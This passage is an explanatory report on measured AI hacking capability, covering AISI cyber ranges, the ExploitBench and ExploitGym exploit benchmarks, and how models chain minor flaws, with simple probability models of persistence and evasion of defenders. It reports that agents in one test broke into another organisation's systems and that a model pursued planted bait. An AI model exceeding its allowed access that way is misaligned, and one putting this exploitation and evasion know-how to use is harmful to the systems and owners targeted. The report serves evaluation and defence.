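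A month later, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. It did not finish Cooling Tower, where it got stuck in the office IT part of the network before reaching the industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then solved The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later put GPT-5.5 at three of ten. It also reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, making it the first model to finish Cooling Tower.

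In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model solved the full range once in ten attempts and completed an average of 17 steps. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best of them solved the range seven times in ten.

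| Model | Full solves of The Last Ones | Average steps out of 32 | Full solves of Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | none | 16 | none |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 (2 of 10 in the first report) | not given | none |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | not given | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 | not given |

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones could be luck. The overall rise is harder to attribute to luck, because the average number of steps completed rose along with the number of full solves, and several models from different companies have now finished the test.

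### Persistence and skill

Persistence could explain much of this. Suppose a sequence has 32 steps, each try at a step works half the time, and a failed try only uses up tokens. An agent that gets one try at each step completes the sequence about once in four billion runs. With up to five tries at each step, it succeeds 36% of the time, and with up to seven, 78%, even though it is no more likely to succeed on any single try.

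More tries help only if the agent has some chance of succeeding at every step. If one of the 32 steps is beyond its ability, its chance of completing the sequence is zero however many tries it gets, just as a fuzzer never finds a bug in code that its harness never calls.

On the ranges, too, older models seem to stop improving earlier than newer ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared five models on The Last Ones and found that the oldest, Sonnet 4.5, stopped improving within 100 million tokens, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. The newer Mythos Preview also levelled off, but near the end of the range, where it had few steps left to gain. Folkerts and colleagues had seen no plateau up to the same budget, so the point at which older models stall is not settled. AISI found that newer models benefit most from higher limits.

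AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, reached step 7 of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled with most of the range left, and more tokens did not get it any further. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

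A 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro. The price of one Opus run would cover 71 DeepSeek runs, but the average DeepSeek run made less progress than Sonnet 4.5.

Holding the token limit fixed isolates, or nearly isolates, the effect of skill. AISI estimated that Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% chance of completing a hacking task that takes an expert 16 minutes when limited to 2.5 million tokens. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was solving AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt under the same limit. Each would take an expert an estimated eight hours or more.

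McFadyen and colleagues also examined whether newer models solved tasks that older ones could not, solved the same tasks more reliably, or used fewer tokens on them. On hacking tasks, newer models did all three, and the new solves and reliability gains were concentrated on the harder tasks. Token savings were less consistent across the other subjects they tested. So most of the progress was in what the models could do with a long run, and a test with a small budget would have missed part of it.

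Some of this skill may come from the harness, the software that gives the model its tools, keeps its notes and decides what it sees next. This is different from a fuzzing harness. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Claude Mythos finished Booz Allen's network attack test at first, and that a cheap harness then closed the gap. Someone with an older model may therefore be able to gain part of the missing skill without waiting for a new one. AISI says it cannot measure exactly how much of the gains in its own tests came from the model and how much from the harness.

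### One long run or many short ones

In AISI's example, a short run succeeds 5% of the time and a long run 30%. An attacker could instead split the 50 million tokens for one long run into 25 short runs of 2 million each. If each short run had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 72% of the time, far more often than the single long run.

But 5% is an average over many tasks. The model might solve one task in twenty every time and never solve the other nineteen, in which case the success rate would still be 5% after 25 short runs. Both cases produce the same average, so an attacker cannot tell from it whether trying again is worthwhile.

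Results fall between these cases, depending on the target. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts on The Last Ones, which suggests that repeated runs could help. If its true success rate is 10%, ten new runs would have a 65% chance of at least one success. AISI's longest single tasks look more like the all-or-nothing case. With 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt. It solved the sixth on every attempt only after AISI removed the token limit, so for that task a longer run helped more than starting again.

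Failures on one task are correlated because fresh runs share the same model and the same obstacle, even though they don't influence each other. One failure is therefore a sign that the next run will probably fail too. Suppose an attacker starts out considering every success rate from zero to 100% equally likely. They would give the first attempt a one in two chance of success, but after nine failures they would give the tenth only a one in eleven chance.

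A model can also repeat the same failure within a run. In McFadyen and colleagues' software engineering test, a model could submit unlimited answers and was told each time whether it was right. It still failed in 31.3% of runs, and nearly all of those ended because it had given essentially the same answer at least three times in a row. Only 0.3% of all runs used up their tokens. On a test that involved more command-line work, 13.2% ran out of tokens and 21.0% ended in repetition. Budget was a real constraint on that test, as it probably is in hacking, but many failing models had stopped trying new approaches.

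On the same command-line test, McFadyen and colleagues compared one deep run with ten shallower runs that shared the same total budget. The ten runs solved 72.0% of tasks on average, compared with 65.7% for the single run. They did better only when the combined budget reached 5 to 10 million tokens, because each run needed enough depth to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and Opus 4.6 did worse with it split. These were not hacking tasks, but they involve similar work, and the results suggest that an attacker with a strong model would do better to let it continue than to keep restarting it.

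On a real system, a second run may not have to start from the beginning. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, RAND, an American research institute, observed one AI model using progress that a different model had made on the same target, which saved time and money. A failed attack can help the next one if the victim does not clean up properly.

### Harder networks

By the second half of 2026, The Last Ones was no longer hard enough to separate the best models. AISI spent five months building a more secure network, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional research company, with three separate groups of Windows accounts and machines and no planted route for the agent to find. Its defences include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automatic protection against malicious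 activity. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took control of the research network in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

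*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the newer model's median run used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. If AISI had stopped at 50 million tokens, as in its earlier study, at least half of the model's twelve successes would have counted as failures. Because every run succeeded, the cost per success was the average cost of a run. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded every time, but its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

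AISI says the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen on its earlier ranges. The designers had not left a puzzle with a known answer, so the result is some evidence against the objection that agents succeed only where somebody has made sure a solution exists.

The result has its own limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the result does not show what public users would get from them. A misconfigured router also gave the agents a better starting position than the designers intended, and one Windows protection was off because it worked poorly in the simulation. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services, while most organisations rely on the cloud.

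Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reached a more cautious conclusion about one of the same models. It found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. AISI and Irregular may define "hardened" differently, and the router at AISI may have made some difference. Both found GPT-6 Astra stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol. On Irregular's individual vulnerability tasks, the average success rate rose from 85% for Sol to 100% for Astra.

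Not every current model matches the strongest results. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tested both models on three new ranges with better security than The Last Ones. They performed about equally well, but neither completed AISI's hardest range.

### When somebody is watching

None of these networks had a person defending it. AISI's earlier ranges had no defensive software either, and the agents were not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy added automatic protection but had no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts and remove the intruder. RAND argues that tests of AI hacking should include active defenders.

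Their absence affects persistence more than most other abilities. Suppose each try at some step has a 1% chance of working, and each failure has a 1% chance of alerting a defender who ends the attack. With no defender, an agent that never gives up succeeds eventually. With one, it succeeds about half the time, however large its budget. In general, if each try works with probability *p* and each failure leads to discovery with probability *d*, the chance of success before discovery is

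*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

If the defender notices 5% of failures instead of 1%, the intruder's chance of success drops to about 17%. Using more tokens cannot raise that chance, but a more skilled agent can, by needing fewer tries or making its failures harder to notice.

There is little sign so far that agents are getting better at evading detection as they get better at breaking in. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol at attacking networks and exploiting vulnerabilities, but scored about the same on evasion (52% versus 51%). This is one company's comparison of two models, and the tasks may not closely resemble a monitored network.

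The 17% limit also applies only to a single target. An attacker who wants a particular company's research has to accept that limit or find a better agent, but a criminal who will take any company's money can move on after being caught. With a 17% chance at each of six independent networks, the criminal would have about a two in three chance of getting into at least one.

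## Turning a single flaw into a working exploit

Google's Pixel team spent far longer exploiting the two flaws than finding them. Until early 2026, AI models were also much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Three tests published since then suggest this changed within months, although much of the evidence comes from software with some protections switched off.

### From a crash to control

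A crash often means that a program has used memory it should not have touched. In the row of numbered slots described earlier, a flaw might let an attacker overwrite one wrong slot with a value the attacker cannot choose. That may be enough to stop the program, but to take it over, the attacker has to turn this overwrite into a reliable way to read or change any slot they like. Researchers call a reusable ability like this a primitive. An exploit builds one primitive on another until the attacker's own code runs.

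Some flaws never become working exploits. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that lets many customers share one cloud computer. A customer could easily have used the flaw to crash the shared machine, but the model could not produce a working exploit.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) explains why turning a flaw into a working exploit is so hard. An attacker has to work out where data will sit in memory while the program runs, and the source code alone is not enough to determine this. The Linux kernel is especially difficult because other programs constantly rearrange the memory the attacker is trying to predict, and some flaws depend on timing that the attacker only partly controls. An exploit for one version may fail on the next, and a crash reveals little about what went wrong.

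Anthropic says a shortage of experts has historically limited exploit development more than any other step. According to Carlini and colleagues, a skilled researcher typically needed days to weeks to write an exploit for each flaw, even with the patch to work from.

### Automatic exploits before AI agents

Researchers tried to automate this skill long before language models could write code. Wang and colleagues cite AEG, a 2011 system by Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues, which treated a program's input like the unknown in an algebra problem. As AEG followed the program, it recorded the condition that each branch in the code placed on the input. When it reached a flaw, it added the condition that the attacker gains control, then used a solver to look for an input that met all the conditions and would therefore work as an exploit. AEG produced 16 exploits for 14 open-source projects, two of which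 used previously unreported flaws.

This approach struggles with large programs because each yes-or-no decision can double the number of paths to follow. Forty decisions in a row can create about a trillion paths. Someone also has to define in advance what counts as gaining control for each kind of flaw. Wang and colleagues note that such systems often depended on a particular kind of flaw, a fixed form of exploit or a program with some defences switched off.

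In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven machines found, exploited and patched flaws without human help. The contest ran on a custom operating system with only seven system calls (the requests a program can make of the kernel), compared with more than 300 in Linux. The organisers wrote the target programs and planted the flaws in them. The winning machine, Mayhem, then entered a contest against human teams and finished last.

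### Firefox 147

Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues reported in March 2026 that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. It also wrote an exploit for one of them that worked only in a test environment. Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts to turn the vulnerabilities into working exploits. A month later, Carlini and colleagues reported that they had rerun the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits. In 29 more attempts, it gained control of a processor register, a substantial step towards a full exploit.

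Anthropic describes the test in more detail in its June 2026 system card for a later model, Mythos 5. The model receives crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, sorted into 50 categories, along with a copy of the browser's JavaScript engine. It makes five attempts from each category, 250 in total. An attempt succeeds if the model reads a secret and copies it to another folder, which ordinary JavaScript cannot do. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 attempts (88.4%). In the same card, Mythos Preview succeeded in 177 (70.8%), which is close to the original result, and the newer Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8%.

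The 181 successes are successful attempts, not distinct flaws. Part of the task is to choose a promising crash from those available, so many of the successes may rely on the same few flaws. Choosing well is a useful skill, since an attacker needs only one good flaw. But the result does not show that Mythos Preview could exploit a typical Firefox crash.

The test also used the JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox or its other outer defences. Against the real browser, an attacker who succeeded would still need to escape the sandbox. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives some evidence that this extra step matters. In earlier years, researchers had escaped the sandbox several times by a similar route, and Mozilla changed Firefox's design to close the route instead of fixing each case. In Mozilla's logs, AI models tried the same route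 many times and failed.

### ExploitBench

A pass-or-fail test does not show how far a failed attempt got. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) therefore divides exploitation into 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. Brumley also co-wrote the AEG paper and co-founded the company behind Mayhem.

The targets were 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, with V8's normal protections on. The model received the source code, the patch and a short description of the flaw, but no example that triggered it. It had 300 turns and could submit code for grading any number of times.

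A program graded the models' code. To test whether a model could read memory, for instance, the program hid a random number and checked whether the submitted code returned it. It repeated such checks with different memory layouts, so code that relied on one lucky address failed.

V8 has a sandbox, separate from the browser's, that isolates the memory holding a web page's objects. The table shows for how many of the 41 flaws each model reached each stage in at least one of three attempts.

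| Model | Reached the faulty code | Triggered the flaw | Built a primitive inside V8's sandbox | Got outside V8's sandbox | Ran its own code | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
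| Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.81 |

Every model usually reached the faulty code, as expected, since the patch shows where it is. They differed in how much further they got. Opus 4.7 triggered 24 flaws but never escaped V8's sandbox. Mythos Preview escaped it on 21 flaws and ran its own code on 18 of those.

Lee and Brumley also ran a version in which the software prompted models to continue if they stopped early. In that version, Mythos Preview exploited 16 flaws to run its own code. Across both versions it succeeded on 21 different flaws, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares this kind of success to taking over a single browser tab, so an attacker would still have to escape the browser's sandbox.

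Mythos Preview's 123 attempts in the main version cost $204 each, or about $25,000 in total, which is roughly $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws it exploited. Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for a flaw like these against the version of V8 in use at the time.

### Models that give up too soon

Lee and Brumley thought the public models failed because of limited reasoning rather than a limited budget. If the models had run out of turns, most failures would have come at the 300-turn limit, and they did not. But a model can also stop early because it gives up, which does not necessarily mean it has reached the limit of its reasoning.

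*Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) tested this with two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, on the same 41 flaws, with the limit raised to 2,000 turns. When the models could stop at any time, they stopped early in more than 90% of runs. When the software prompted them to continue, DeepSeek's average rose from 3.07 to 4.90 of the 16 capabilities, and MiMo's from 3.02 to 5.39.

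Most of the benefit came early. DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 capabilities between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. By then it tried to stop on about 40% of turns.

The models were also sometimes wrong about what they could not do. When DeepSeek labelled a capability impossible, it later achieved it in the same run 10.6% of the time. For MiMo, the figure was 13.7%. A human expert who makes the same mistake may abandon the project, but an operator can easily order an agent to try again.

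On the 21 flaws that Mythos Preview had exploited, MiMo's best results over three runs covered 32.4% of the capabilities when it could quit and 53.3% when it had to continue. A further refinement by Kang and colleagues raised this to 67.0%. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, had scored 58.6% on the same flaws with 300 turns. The open-weight MiMo overtook it on this measure with many more turns, but the measure also counts capabilities that fall well short of running code.

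So Lee and Brumley's evidence doesn't rule out a budget limit, because it doesn't show whether a model reached the limit of its ability or just stopped trying. Skill still mattered a great deal. Even with the extra turns, both open-weight models scored lower on the 20 flaws that Mythos Preview had failed to exploit than on the other 21. DeepSeek also gained less from continuing on those 20 flaws, an average of 1.20 capabilities compared with 2.44 on the rest.

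### ExploitGym

ExploitGym covers a much wider range of software. Wang and colleagues collected 898 patched flaws: 520 in programs from OSS-Fuzz projects, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model has two hours to turn each flaw into an exploit, starting from an input that triggers the flaw and without seeing the patch. To succeed, it must fetch a secret that it can reach only by running code with privileges it should not have. In the main test, the protections were off.

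Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120 and the older GPT-5.4 on 54. None of the other four models succeeded on more than 15. GPT-5.5's attempts cost an average of $34.55 each, or about $31,000 for the whole set and $259 per success.

These totals include only exploits that used the supplied flaw. Mythos Preview fetched the secret from 226 targets in all, and GPT-5.5 from 210. In most of the extra cases that Wang and colleagues examined, the model had found a more useful flaw near the supplied one. More rarely, it abandoned the supplied flaw as useless and searched for a new one. Some of these other flaws may already have been public, because the test uses old versions of the software.

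An attacker does not care which flaw works, so the 226 successes (a quarter of all targets) better indicate what an attacker would gain. The 157 successes are more useful to a defender who wants to know how dangerous a particular flaw is.

Longer runs again helped the stronger model most. Given six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still exploiting new flaws well after the two-hour mark. The models also succeeded on different flaws. Only Mythos Preview exploited 56 of them, and only GPT-5.5 exploited another 26. An attacker could therefore exploit more flaws by switching models as well as by letting one run longer.

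### With the protections on

Wang and colleagues then took every success and ran it again with standard protections, including address randomisation and V8's sandbox.

| Target | Mythos Preview, protections off | Mythos Preview, protections on | GPT-5.5, protections off | GPT-5.5, protections on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz programs | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
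| Total | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

The protections stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and about 83% of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.4's successes fell from 54 to three, and every other model's fell to zero. Without the protections, GPT-5.4 had turned a crash that appeared only in a debugging version of V8 into a complete exploit for the normal version, but it could not do so with them on.

The protections also widened the gap between models. Mythos Preview had about 1.3 times as many successes as GPT-5.5 with the protections off and 2.1 times as many with them on. Tests without the protections therefore understate how much a better model helps against well-protected software.

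Some of the drop may be due to chance. A model that can exploit a flaw half the time will fail on about half of its reruns even if nothing has changed. The second test also left out every flaw the model had failed to exploit the first time, although it might have succeeded on a few of them with another try. A full run with the protections on would therefore probably have given a result a little higher than forty-five.

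The success rate on V8 flaws in ExploitGym, 17 out of 185, is much lower than Mythos Preview's 18 out of 41 in ExploitBench, where V8's protections were also on. ExploitBench gave the model three attempts and showed it the patch. ExploitGym also includes many crashes found by fuzzers, which Wang and colleagues consider less likely to be exploitable. How often a model can exploit a V8 flaw depends heavily on which flaws the testers choose, so no single percentage describes it.

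### Newer models and newer flaws

Scores on both benchmarks rose quickly in the second half of 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 had scored 78% in June. On a revised ExploitGym with 869 flaws and no time limit, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 42.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 30.3%, and a version of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards reached 30.4%. In May, the best model had succeeded on about 17% of the original set.

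The revised ExploitGym keeps the model offline, partly to prevent cheating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an earlier incident in which agents taking the test broke into another organisation's systems. OpenAI later put bait in a simulated version, and GPT-5.6 Sol pursued the bait in about half of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

A perfect score on old flaws is also hard to interpret because the model's training data may have included descriptions of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this may have inflated the ExploitBench result. In one task, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw and used that one to run its own code.

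Mythos Preview had taken a very different approach to the same assigned flaw. Known exploits for it worked only some of the time, but the model wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee had once discussed the model's approach privately with someone who had written an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. He knew of no public information on the technique, so the model is unlikely to have relied on memory. It has done so in other cases, however. Carlini and colleagues saw it refer to published walkthroughs for a few Linux kernel flaws.

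ExploitBench changes memory layouts, which prevents the simplest kind of copying. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that contained a hard-coded address, and none earned credit for it. But a model that has memorized the general method can still adapt it, as a human researcher would.

To reduce the role of memorization, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after GPT-6 Astra's training data ended. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits. GPT-6 Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test.

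The fall from 100% to 39.0% probably overstates the effect of memory. The original benchmark gives partial credit and combines the results of several attempts, while the new one measures how often the model runs its own code. The new benchmark also includes attacks on official Chrome releases, and some of its flaws may be impossible to exploit in this way. The improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is easier to interpret because both models faced the same new flaws.

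### When the model must find its own flaw

All of these benchmarks give the model a known flaw. This is realistic for an attacker who starts from a public patch, but it leaves out the search needed for a zero-day. In a separate Anthropic test, the model must find and exploit a flaw in fully patched software, starting from about 830 of the entry points that OSS-Fuzz uses. Mythos 5 caused a memory-related crash or something worse on 80.0% of the targets but took full control of only 13, or about 1.6%.

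That is far below its 88.4% on Firefox. The two tests use different programs, and many of the OSS-Fuzz targets may contain no flaw that could give an attacker full control. Still, the comparison shows how much success depends on starting with a good flaw. Mythos Preview took full control of 12 targets in the same OSS-Fuzz test, so Mythos 5 did not improve on it there as much as it did on Firefox.

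### Who ran the tests

AI developers helped with much of this work. Anthropic alone produced the Firefox comparison. University researchers designed ExploitGym, but its authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The results for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 came from a collaboration with Anthropic. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that every model had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had an extra instruction file.

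A Claude model alone judged whether those runs had used the intended flaw. In a check against human experts, it made two mistakes in 58 cases, both times accepting an exploit that used another flaw. Such mistakes may have raised the figure of 157 slightly. They would not affect the count of 226 targets from which Mythos Preview fetched the secret, because that count does not depend on a judge.

ExploitBench's results depend less on trust. Anthropic ran its own models, but Lee and Brumley checked the results and transcripts, and the grading program doesn't rely on anyone's opinion. Epoch AI, a research group that compares models across many benchmarks, also concluded that Mythos Preview was a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws. Older tests had not shown this because several models already scored close to the maximum. But Epoch's analysis draws on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, so it doesn't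 independently replicate their findings.

Most of the leading results also come from models without their usual safeguards. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model, such as the two that Kang and colleagues tested, doesn't face a company's filters.

The best outside evidence from the second half of the year is Irregular's FrontierCyber test, which uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top category.

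OpenAI's experts got a stronger result when they let GPT-6 Astra work on a widely used browser with up to 64 helper agents. They supervised the run for safety but gave the model no ideas. After 29 hours it had a working exploit chain, but the experts then found that the test version lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked the model to adapt the exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours.

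## Joining minor weaknesses into a chain

A chain fails if any one of its links fails, which is why chains used to be hard to build. Suppose a chain needs four links and each attempt at a link has a 10% chance of working. An attacker who can only try all four at once, and who learns nothing from a failure, needs about 10,000 tries on average. An attacker who can test each link separately and keep the ones that work needs about ten tries per link, or 40 in total. At $10 a try, roughly what AISI paid for an average run on its hacking tasks, testing the links separately costs about $400 instead of $100,000.

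If a chain has *k* links that each work with probability *p*, the attacker needs an average of 1/*p*^*k* tries at the whole chain if any failure means starting over, or *k*/*p* tries at single links if a failed link can be retried on its own.

### Which links an attacker can check

Most real chains probably fall between these two cases, because some links have no visible effect until another link is in place. The table keeps the 10% chance and changes only how the attacker can test the links.

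| How the attacker can test the four links | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
| Each one separately | 40 |
| Two separately, the other two only as a pair | 120 |
| As two pairs | 200 |
| One separately, the other three only as a group | 1,010 |
| All four only together | 10,000 |

The largest group of weaknesses that must be tested together accounts for most of the work. A single pair adds some work, but a group of three makes the chain take about 25 times as much work as it would if each weakness could be tested separately.

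The low figures also assume that retries are independent. As with AISI's tasks, repeated failures at one link may mean that the model cannot build it at all, in which case the other three links are not enough for a break-in. The finished links must also work together. A flaw that reveals the memory layout of one program does not help if the next link attacks a different program. If half of all finished sets did not fit and the attacker had to start again each time, the average would rise from 40 tries to 80, still far below 10,000.

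ExploitBench grades 16 capabilities automatically, which is some evidence that software can check partial progress. These capabilities are stages in exploiting a single flaw, but some of them, such as reading memory or escaping a sandbox, are also what an attacker gains from one flaw in a chain and uses to exploit the next.

Memory errors are the easiest links to check because standard tools detect them reliably. Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, and all 112 were real. Logic flaws are harder to check because the program runs as written, but the code breaks a rule that the designers took for granted, such as the rule that only authorised users may log in. The program doesn't crash, so a fuzzer doesn't detect the flaw, and Carlini and colleagues could not confirm the model's reports of logic flaws with the near-perfect accuracy they had for memory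 errors. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways to find such flaws with language models and reports that the simplest methods worked best.

However, an attacker may only need to know whether a flaw supplies what the next link in the chain requires, which doesn't take a general test for logic flaws. Carlini and colleagues describe a case where the Linux kernel deliberately gives ordinary programs an address that address randomisation is supposed to hide. This sets off no alarm, but an attacker with a test machine can check whether the address is correct. A defender has to decide whether the behaviour is a flaw at all, which is harder.

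### A larger stock of weaknesses

So far the attacker has built each link from scratch. An attacker who already knows of a number of minor weaknesses instead has to find some that can be chained together.

Suppose a chain has four roles, such as getting in, learning the memory layout, escaping the sandbox and taking control of the kernel, and the attacker has ten weaknesses for each role. That makes 10,000 possible chains. Most will not work, because a weakness in one role usually does not supply what the next one needs. If one pair in 20 connects, and the three connections are independent, one chain in 8,000 works, so the attacker can expect 1.25 working chains on average.

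With 20 weaknesses for each role, there are 160,000 combinations, and the expected number of working chains rises to 20. The attacker does not have to try every combination, because they can test neighbouring pairs instead. Doubling the stock from 10 to 20 weaknesses per role raises the number of pairs to test from 300 to 1,200, so four times as much testing gives an expected 16 times as many working chains. If defenders fix half of the original 10 weaknesses in each role, the expected number of chains falls to 0.08.

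These numbers make the attacker's position look stronger than it is, because real flaws are not spread evenly over the roles. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes the case of radare2, a hobby project that provides a free tool for analysing programs. Its maintainer, pancake, had spent years fuzzing and checking its code, about a million lines, and had already fixed the bugs that another AI service found. He then received 372 reports from Anthropic's scanner and found no false positives among them. But if most of those flaws do the same job, which is to let a malicious file take over or crash radare2, an attacker gains hundreds of ways to fill one role and still has no way to fill the next.

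Maintainers are not clearing the backlog of reported flaws quickly. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its models to find flaws in important software. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes after seven months, against thousands of reports. His count must be narrow, since pancake notes that a single Firefox release contained 271 fixes for flaws that Mythos had found. Even so, either count leaves a large gap between reports and fixes.

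### Two harmless flaws in OpenBSD

The clearest public example of individually harmless flaws combining to cause a failure is a crash in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security that often runs firewalls and routers. Mythos Preview found it in 27-year-old code, and OpenBSD has since patched it.

The first flaw was that OpenBSD checked only one end of a range of numbers in an incoming network message. Carlini and colleagues write that this is typically harmless, because a message with a nonsensical number has the same effect as a normal one. The second flaw was a step that would crash the machine, but only if a number in the message met two conditions that seem to contradict each other, so no ordinary message could reach it. The missing check allowed a number so far out of range that OpenBSD's arithmetic went wrong and both conditions came out true. Anyone who could open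 a network connection to the machine could therefore crash it repeatedly.

An attacker who tests by watching for crashes can test these two links only together. As with the FFmpeg flaw, the model could avoid this limitation by reading the code, in this case to work out what the missing check would permit.

The crash was the most serious result of a thousand runs, which together cost under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found it cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. The crash also gave an attacker no access to the machine.

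Some outsiders doubted that the discovery required an unusually strong model. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that a small open-weight model recovered the core of the OpenBSD chain. AISLE sells a competing system for finding and fixing flaws, so it, like Anthropic, has an interest in the comparison. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* identifies the model as GPT-OSS-120b and says that it reconstructed the whole published chain in one run and produced a patch close to the real one. Another open-weight model, Qwen3 32B, classified the same code as robust. In separate tests by a group called Vidoc, Opus 4.6 reproduced the flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

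However, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* points out that AISLE's models received the relevant pieces of code, a description of what to look for and hints about the type of bug. This is a serious objection, because most of Anthropic's thousand runs went on finding the right place to look. AISLE showed that a cheap model can sometimes identify how two flaws connect when it is given both. Even with this help, joining flaws seems to have been harder than finding a single one. All eight models that AISLE tested found a single-flaw vulnerability in FreeBSD, a related operating system, but the same post says that only one found the OpenBSD pair.

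### Chains in the Linux kernel

The OpenBSD chain only stops a machine. On Linux, Mythos Preview built chains that take one over. Carlini and colleagues have nearly a dozen examples in which it combined two, three and sometimes four flaws. Each chain starts from an ordinary user's account and ends with full control of the machine. (Several thousand scans for a way to do the same from outside, over the network, failed.)

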